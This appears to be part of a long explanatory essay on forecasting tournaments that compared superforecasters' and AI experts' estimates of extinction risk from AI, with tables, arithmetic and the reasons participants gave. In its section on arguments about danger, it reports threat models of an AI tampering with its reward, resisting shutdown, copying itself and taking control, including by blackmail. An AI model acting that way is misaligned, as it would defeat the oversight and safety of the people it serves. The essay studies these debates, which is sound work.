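The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about the other man-made risks. These are the medians for a catastrophe by 2100, with each risk judged by the experts in that field:

| Cause of catastrophe | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
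| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 2 |

AI has the widest gap on either measure, at almost ten percentage points and a factor of 5.6. It stands out less on extinction. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, against 0.074% for the superforecasters, a factor of 7.4. The factor for AI is 7.9. There were few nuclear experts, so their median is uncertain, but the similar ratios are a reason not to explain the AI gap purely by something specific to AI, such as superforecasters' unfamiliarity with machine learning.

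Experts put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at 0.004%, practically the same as the superforecasters' 0.0043%. Karger had thought before the tournament that experts might exaggerate every small probability, but this result, which he reports, counts against that explanation. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from millions of years of evidence. The two groups disagreed about risks that had no such record, where they had to rely on judgment.

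The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher ones, on average, for biological and nuclear risks. Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient, whatever the threat. But he also points out that the forecasts would be correlated if people expected AI to make pathogens and nuclear war more dangerous, so the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

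### Later AI, or safer AI?

Superforecasters might have given a lower extinction risk because they expected powerful AI later, or because they thought it would be less dangerous when it came. No question in the tournament separated these explanations, but the postmortem survey included questions that did. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, or TAI by 2070.

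Hadshar does not divide the gap between the two causes, but the published medians allow a rough attempt. For any one forecaster,

P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if no AGI by 2070).

The survey supplies both halves of the first product, and the same calculation works for TAI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
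|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Product | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9.2 |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Product | 0.038% | 0.45% | 11.8 |

Most of the gap between superforecasters and experts on AGI comes from their different views of how dangerous it would be. Adopting the experts' timelines alone would have raised the product of the superforecasters' two estimates from 0.13% to 0.2%, while adopting only the experts' view of the danger would have raised it to 0.78%. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, timelines account for 19% of the gap.

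When TAI is used instead of AGI, differences in timelines account for about 56% of the gap between the groups' risk estimates. The groups disagreed more about whether explosive economic growth would happen than about whether AI would be able to replace human workers. The experts also thought TAI was only half as dangerous as AGI, while the superforecasters put the risk at 1% for both.

The AGI calculation deserves more weight because it captures more of the risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered the survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts who later answered it had put the risk at 2%. The AGI products are about 60% of those figures. The TAI products are only 17% and 23% of them, respectively, so on these numbers most of the risk came from futures without TAI by 2070, which the TAI calculation leaves out.

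All this treats a group's medians as if they were one person's answers, which can give a result that is far off. Suppose three forecasters give AGI probabilities of 10%, 20% and 80%, and put the risk of extinction if AGI arrives at 10%, 1% and 2%. Multiplying each forecaster's two numbers gives 1%, 0.2% and 1.6%, with a median of 1%. But multiplying the median AGI probability of 20% by the median risk of 2% gives 0.4%. A proper split would require the individual answers.

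The survey's wording causes another difficulty, because it asked for the probability of "human extinction" given AGI without mentioning a cause, while the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert across all fields had put it at 6%. Superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave the same figures in the survey when told to assume AGI. Hadshar compares 1% with 0.225% and says that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed AGI. This is right if they took the question to be about AI, as most probably did. If they took it literally, assuming AGI may have made little difference to their forecasts.

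The gap in perceived danger also narrows when the deadline is later. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate is thus six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only 2.3 times for 2200. Part of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AGI is may therefore be a disagreement about how soon after its arrival it would cause extinction.

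Karger's interpretation of the tournament is consistent with the AGI calculation. He notes that both groups expected rapid progress. For instance, the AI experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. He thinks the participants disagreed much more about whether this progress would bring serious risks and whether governments would step in.

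### The arguments about danger

The teams' written summaries give the reasons on both sides. Karger warns that the institute's account of them relies on research assistants who had to condense an enormous amount of text. As with timelines, few of the arguments clearly belong to one group.

Much of the discussion was about how AI could kill everyone, which sceptics argued would be logistically difficult. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors worldwide, but two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes without contact with the outside world. Sceptics argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea. One team compared this to expecting it to exterminate the world's raccoons. The AI would also need to take over mines, chip factories and robot production, which would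 give the armed forces of several nuclear powers time to attack it.

Those who thought extinction more likely suggested that AI could cause it with engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanobots, attacks on supply chains or a computer virus that launches nuclear weapons. Some argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would invent weapons nobody had yet thought of. Sceptics replied that designing a pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that AI could also help people develop vaccines and other defences.

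A better answer to the point about remote villages is that AI might kill people without seeking them out. One team imagined an AI lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another suggested that it might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. These scenarios are far-fetched, but living far from a city would not protect anyone from them. The logistical argument, which works well against a war of extermination, is therefore much weaker against a change to the whole environment.

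It also applies only to literal extinction. A reader commenting on Hadshar's post wondered what the participants would have said about humanity permanently losing control of its future, with most people still alive. The tournament's extinction question would not resolve "yes" if a few thousand people survived, though that outcome would still be bad. Hadshar replied that the organisers had probably chosen extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define.

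Another argument was over why an AI would want to harm anyone. Sceptics saw no reason for ill will. A vastly superior AI might regard people as ants, or as a resource worth controlling, and it could find far more raw material in space than on Earth. The usual reply was that the danger doesn't depend on ill will. One team's AI expert argued as follows:

1. Developers train an AI to maximise a reward.
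2. In most plausible cases, the AI can get the reward more cheaply by tampering with the mechanism that delivers it than by doing the task.
3. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down.
4. The AI would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them.

Others added that an AI maximising a number without limit would keep needing more computers, and might eventually turn all available matter into them. The sceptics' point about hatred doesn't answer this argument. Their point about space is a slightly better answer, but an AI that sought resources elsewhere could still have reason to stop people from switching it off. The argument is weakest in assuming that a trained system would pursue its reward so single-mindedly and that it would be capable of resisting.

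Some participants feared that AI would become powerful too suddenly for anyone to react. An AI about as capable as a human researcher could improve its own design, and each improved version could then improve the next. One team guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, might start this loop. Others mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do simple arithmetic even though nobody had programmed it to.

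Hadshar lists no direct rebuttals to this, but arguments the teams made elsewhere apply to it. If AGI needs new scientific breakthroughs, larger models won't suddenly produce it. One team expected hostile governments, criminals and protesters to attack AI systems, for instance by corrupting their training data, which would slow development and might sometimes reverse it. A system that can rewrite its own code quickly may still have to wait for physical experiments.

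Participants disagreed about whether developers would learn to give AI systems safe goals in time. Optimists pointed out that AI safety had become a popular field of research, and one team warned that forecasters tend to underestimate defences against new threats. Some expected developers to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Pessimists thought that safety research was falling behind. They cited a 2022 forecasting tournament on the site Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The pessimists admitted that this was a single data point. They also worried that companies would put profit first, that people would dismiss the danger because it sounded strange, and that engineers might get only a few attempts at making a very powerful system safe.

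The last dispute was about whether people would hand over control to AI. Sceptics thought that nobody would put AI in charge of anything dangerous enough to cause extinction. One of them argued that because nuclear weapons take time to arrive, a commander would gain nothing from a machine's faster decisions and would risk it misreading a sensor. But another team wrote that militaries were already looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, so they would be tempted to involve AI. Pessimists also expected people outside the military to give AI more and more responsibility because it was efficient and convenient. Some optimists trusted governments to regulate AI once it became a threat, while some pessimists thought regulation was impossible.

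Most of these disputes depend on how companies, armies and governments will behave. Knowledge of machine learning helps with the arguments about rewards and self-improvement, but it's not obvious that an AI researcher knows better than a superforecaster what a general will do with a new weapon. In the comments on Hadshar's post, one reader argued that expertise matters more in forecasting AI than in forecasting geopolitics, partly because similar past cases are much harder to find for AI. Another replied that extinction by AI would involve some kind of war or struggle, so predicting it is partly geopolitical forecasting, and that superforecasters know more about geopolitics than AI experts do.

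### Percentages, odds and anchors

Both groups' figures could also depend on how the organisers asked, as the public's did in the survey mentioned earlier. When the institute asked for percentages, the public's median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both estimates fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

The institute then went back to the same people with examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

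The new question changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop in estimates. People rarely see percentages below 1% in daily life, and someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 2% because it feels tiny. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%.

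The examples could equally have pulled the answers down. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on it. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a belief one should use in a calculation.

Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Karger doesn't know whether this would work for most people, and her estimate, unlike forecasts of deaths from AI, could be checked against recorded deaths.

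As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on the experts or the superforecasters. One of its employees, in a personal comment on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter, because if the question had changed the public's estimates by a factor of 600,000, it might still change the experts' by a factor of 600, which would turn 3% into 0.005%.

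The forecasts for 2030 give the employee's side some support. The median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.0001% (one in a million) among superforecasters and 0.02% (one in 5,000) among experts, so both groups were evidently able to give probabilities below 1%. But this doesn't prove that the experts would have given 3% for 2100 regardless of format.

The other objection is that the earlier estimates of AI risk the tournament gave participants may have swayed the experts. A commenter on Hadshar's post noticed how similar these estimates were: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The commenter suspects that the experts were reluctant to move far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting that pull and noticed that many of the estimates came from effective altruists, who might share a bias.

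In a similar case, members of the public lowered their estimates after reading that experts gave extinction about a 5% chance. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, guessed that people had first overstated their fears and then moved towards the experts' figure.

Participants disagreed about how strong the effect had been in the tournament. One, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as the highest estimate a reasonable person could give. If so, the list would have lowered the highest forecasts. Another participant thought the tournament's experts resembled the people who had answered the earlier surveys, and so would have given similar numbers without seeing any. But this participant had also seen some copying, with about an eighth of one team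 using Carlsmith's model and filling in their own numbers.

Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises. The first four are that it will be feasible to build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power (65%), that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), and that some of the dangerous ones will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%). Together these give about 14%, and further premises reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to 5%. The reader who noticed the copying suspects that such models tend to produce answers near 5% whatever the true risk is, because people find it hard to judge each step and drift towards 50%. Four steps at 50% give 6%, and five give 3%. If so, several people can use this method to arrive at about 5% without adding much evidence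 to one another's estimates.

Both groups had the same list, so anchoring on it could explain the gap only if it affected experts much more than superforecasters, which nobody has tested. It may have raised or lowered the experts' 3% somewhat. One commenter suggested in reply that the AI experts gave higher numbers because they knew more about AI.

### How they would spend the money

Before and after the tournament, the institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. In one question they divided an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and in another, 100 new researchers. In a third, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

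The experts gave AI the largest share every time. The superforecasters did too, except when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament and put nuclear risk first and AI second.

This is consistent with their low forecasts. Dividing a fixed sum requires comparing the risks with one another, and superforecasters thought AI was the most likely of the listed causes of extinction, even at 0.38%. The allocations are therefore little evidence of whether superforecasters would want society to spend more on these risks in total. People who forecast 0.38% and people who forecast 3% would be most likely to make different decisions about that total.

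Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded relative to other risks. That would explain why they ranked AI first when adding to existing budgets but second when starting from nothing. They also thought nuclear war was the risk most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, so anyone who wanted to prevent catastrophes as well as extinction had a reason to rank it first.

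## Why did months of argument change so few minds?

During the XPT, the superforecasters came to agree more with one another, but the gap between them and the AI experts remained. On the two tournament questions about timelines, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by about 40%. The spread of the AI experts' answers grew, but so few of them answered that this means little.

Karger and colleagues say it would be puzzling that so few minds changed if the participants were Bayesians, who start with a prior probability and adjust it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. To a Bayesian, another careful person's forecast is itself evidence. If a superforecaster at 0.38% and thirty specialists with a median of 3% learn of each other's forecasts, each side should wonder what the other knows. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot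 keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. So the participants either started from different priors or did not reason as Bayesians.

Karger and colleagues think the result is less puzzling if people with limited time and attention were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. A forecaster who could be embarrassed by a wrong forecast next year has reason to look for flaws in her own view, but less reason when the question resolves in 2100. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

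The second finding suggests that the worried participants misjudged the people they were arguing with. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

### What participants blamed

Some participants had more practical explanations. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote two of them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Damien Laird noticed that team members wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to argue that people were underrating AI, because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought the recent advances were hype.

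Another participant recalled that by the time the superforecasters met the experts, everyone had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required activity on the forum as they had in the first team stage. Someone else doubted that comment threads could change minds on such a complicated subject, and had wanted to set up calls. Scott Alexander, a blogger outside the tournament, suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

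McCluskey's doubt about expertise is only partly justified, because the expert sample did include well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. But there were only about 30 AI experts across the teams, most people used anonymous usernames, and half of all experts dropped out. A superforecaster could easily have gone through the tournament without a long argument with a specialist, or had one without knowing that the other person was a specialist.

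The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on the tournament's full report. It later used an AI model to help compare versions of the paper. According to the model's output, the journal article had not adopted a suggestion for further statistical measures and inference. These would help here, because with so few experts it is hard to tell a real change of opinion from chance.

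If fading effort and missing experts were the main obstacles, a better-organised debate between better-chosen participants should have brought the two sides closer. The institute held such a debate the following spring.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptical about the risk from AI and eleven were concerned. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

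The organisers chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned camp, they wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several members of this camp had strong forecasting records.

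This selection made persuasion harder. The sceptics had already kept their low forecasts through four months of debate, so the organisers had in effect picked people the arguments had not persuaded. The concerned participants were also far more worried than the XPT's AI experts, whose median forecast for extinction was 3%. The two camps are therefore much further apart than typical superforecasters and typical AI experts.

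The organisers asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarise each other's views, then look together for questions that might change their minds. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened when written discussions turned combative.

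The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
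| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001%–2% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned camp became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Only one of the six mentioned a reason that might have come from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

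Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement:

1. The two camps had not engaged with each other's arguments, or the wrong people were taking part.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen later.
4. They disagreed about how to reason about the future in general.

### Did they understand each other?

After the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did, saying that many unlikely things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are theoretical. The sceptics listed rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI safe goals, and commercial pressure on developers to be careless as arguments for concern, and the concerned participants had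 listed all three too.

The match was not complete. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned camp's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The sceptics also gave much more weight than the concerned camp did to the argument that even an unlikely disaster calls for caution. Someone can accept that argument without raising their forecast. The sceptics may therefore have understood the separate points better than they understood why their opponents' probabilities were so high.

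Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. The study addressed the complaints about effort, contact and expertise, and the camps still ended far apart, so those complaints can't explain most of the disagreement. But people can list an opponent's arguments without taking them seriously, and three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the other camp.

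Limited persuasion is also common in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, but the 22 participants in 2023 had little new evidence apart from the news, so it would have been surprising if many had changed sides.

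### How to measure a crux

To test the second explanation, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's view of the long-term risk. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the long-term risk if it happened.

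People often call something a crux if it would change their minds dramatically, even though they are almost sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would matter on average, so they calculated each question's value of information: how much better a person expects her forecast to become once she knows the answer. Their example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice, works like this:

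1. Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%.
2. Her forecast if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers. Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at today's 20%. Since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%, she must fall to 15.7%.
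3. The study scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score below 0. If Alice stays at 20%, she expects a score of 0.2 × log(0.2) + 0.8 × log(0.8) = −0.2173, using logarithms to base 10.
4. If she learns the answer first, she will forecast either 28% or 15.7%, and her expected score rises to −0.2128.
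5. The value of information is the difference, 0.0045. A crystal ball that showed her whether the catastrophe happens would be worth the full 0.2173, so this question gives her 2.1% of the maximum.

Even a question that would move Alice from 20% to 28% is thus worth only a fiftieth as much as knowing the answer for certain. Expressing a question's value as a percentage of the maximum also makes the camps easier to compare, because a sceptic at 0.1% is already so sure that she could learn little from any question in absolute terms.

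Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they both know the answer to a question. Two participants in the study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned camp, put it at 22.9%. The question was whether an evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If the answer was yes, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it was no, Blake would barely move and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

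Blake thought a yes was 15% likely, and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these figures into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The average of the two possible gaps, weighted by this probability, is about 21.7 points, one point less than today's gap. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale rather than in points, and on that scale the question closes 5.35% of the gap, which they translate into 1.2 points.

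Weighted by her own probabilities, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, which is her current forecast, so she does not expect to move on average. The gap is expected to narrow only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's opinion that the alarming result is less likely than Yael thinks. So a question scores well on this measure when the two people disagree about how likely an event is but agree that it would be bad news.

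### The best cruxes and the worst

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. The table shows each camp's median probability for some of the events, and how much of its gap the median pair could expect to close by learning whether the event happens. The deadline is 2030 unless the table gives another.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
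| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | closes 5.4% |
| A robot controlled by AI assembles a detailed model car | 5% | 20% | closes 2.8% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | closes 2.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | closes 2.0% |
| The computation needed for top results falls a hundredfold in a month | 2% | 15% | closes 1.4% |
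| World output exceeds its previous peak by 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | widens 5.3% |
| The US carries out four of twelve proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | widens 7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | widens 10.3% |

The median pair can differ from row to row. Adding up the percentages doesn't give a meaningful total, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

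The question about self-copying AI was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The participants named it after ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a yes was only 1% likely. Most of the expected narrowing would come from a no. After years without the feared result, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%, while the sceptics would stay where they were.

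The question that widened the gap most was whether alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems safe goals, would become less worried. For the median pair, Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Claire was nearly certain that the researchers would not become less worried, so the calculation gives Riley's rise a higher probability than Riley did, which widens the gap.

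No question came close to settling the dispute, and for the sceptics this followed from arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1% or higher, because those cases alone would bring her average above 0.1%. For everyone, 70 years of possible risk would also remain after 2030. The questions were more informative for individuals than for the camps as a whole. If each participant learned the answer to the one question that mattered most to them, the median sceptic would gain 9.5% of the value of knowing the outcome for certain, and the median concerned participant 5.3%.

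Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would learn anything from whether US growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, whether AI wrote review articles and hit apps by itself, or whether the government required testing before companies released AI systems. In some cases the wording was probably the problem. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals. But a question about four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One participant thought examples would be easy to produce, and another thought the answer would depend entirely on the judge.

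The ten-minute answers could also be unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. When the question was repeated as a one-hour exercise, the median was 17%, which meant that the disasters would now lower the risk. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Ten of 22 participants said that explosive economic growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

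People may not react to events as they predict. The concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of political attention to AI. Small differences between questions in the table therefore mean little, but clearly no question closed much of the gap.

### Asking experts for better questions

Better questions might still exist, and the institute looked for them in another study. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events at least 10% likely that would change that probability, and then further events that would matter if the earlier ones happened. These events formed a branching tree of possible futures. The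 researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters were asked to rate by value of information.

They compared some of these questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The best interview question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and a weak response to them, gave the superforecasters 6.3% of the value of perfect foresight. The best website question gave them 0.28%.

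The best of the interview questions for 2030 was about what the researchers call administrative disempowerment. It would resolve positively if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for more than a year. For the superforecasters, it scored 3.6% of the maximum.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight raters, but the pattern matches the adversarial collaboration. Both groups cared about concrete harms, but the experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether researchers had solved alignment. In the 2023 study, an agreed theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues point out that all their experts were highly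 worried about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk rather than from expertise or forecasting skill.

The second explanation, about events before 2030, therefore accounts for little of the gap. Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the XPT and found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

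### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two camps agreed much more about the distant future, which supports the third explanation. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about outcomes up to 3023. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The "bad outcomes" are extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

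| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No bad outcome by 3023 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

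The concerned participants put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned participants expected nearly all of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later. Many sceptics also thought the risk this century was too high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at most kinds of thinking by 2100 but not to become the main force in the world until 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never". They explained the long delay by arguing that many important tasks might still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars, that robots might lag far behind software, and that AI could run short of useful training data. People might also decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of this at about 20%,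 and the median concerned participant at 4%. The concerned camp replied that AI would speed up its own development once it reached human level, and that it could act in the physical world through computer systems or by bribing or blackmailing people.

The camps agree less about the next thousand years than their forecasts suggest, because the bad outcomes include some that most people would survive. Their forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed most for cases where no human intended it. The median probability that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among sceptics, a factor of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. Timing is therefore only part of the disagreement. Like the XPT's teams, the camps also disagreed about whether a capable AI would have a reason to kill people. The sceptics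 thought that only a small part of the huge range of possible goals would give it one, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

### Different starting points

The fourth explanation is that these disputes grew out of more general differences in how people think about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon disappear, while the concerned camp thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer.

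People who use the same method can reach very different answers if they have different starting points. Suppose two people each list five steps, give every step a 60% chance, and multiply the chances to get about 8%. If one lists steps that must all happen for humanity to die out, and the other lists steps that must all happen for it to survive, the first puts the risk of extinction at 8% and the second at 92%. One of the concerned participants described the two camps as doing almost exactly this.

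Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned camp was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether the two camps differed this way in general. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trusted such arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only on AI could be special pleading. Another thought the debate itself might have produced the difference, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will come, while those who expect nothing unprecedented can point to the past.

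The first reader answered that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is wrong too. That is a fair challenge to the concerned camp, but it carries less weight here because the organisers had chosen people who were already unpersuaded.

For each camp, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the XPT's median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned camp's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said it would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the camps did not trust each other's reasoning. They think participants more likely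 saw a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence than simply wanted to agree with them.

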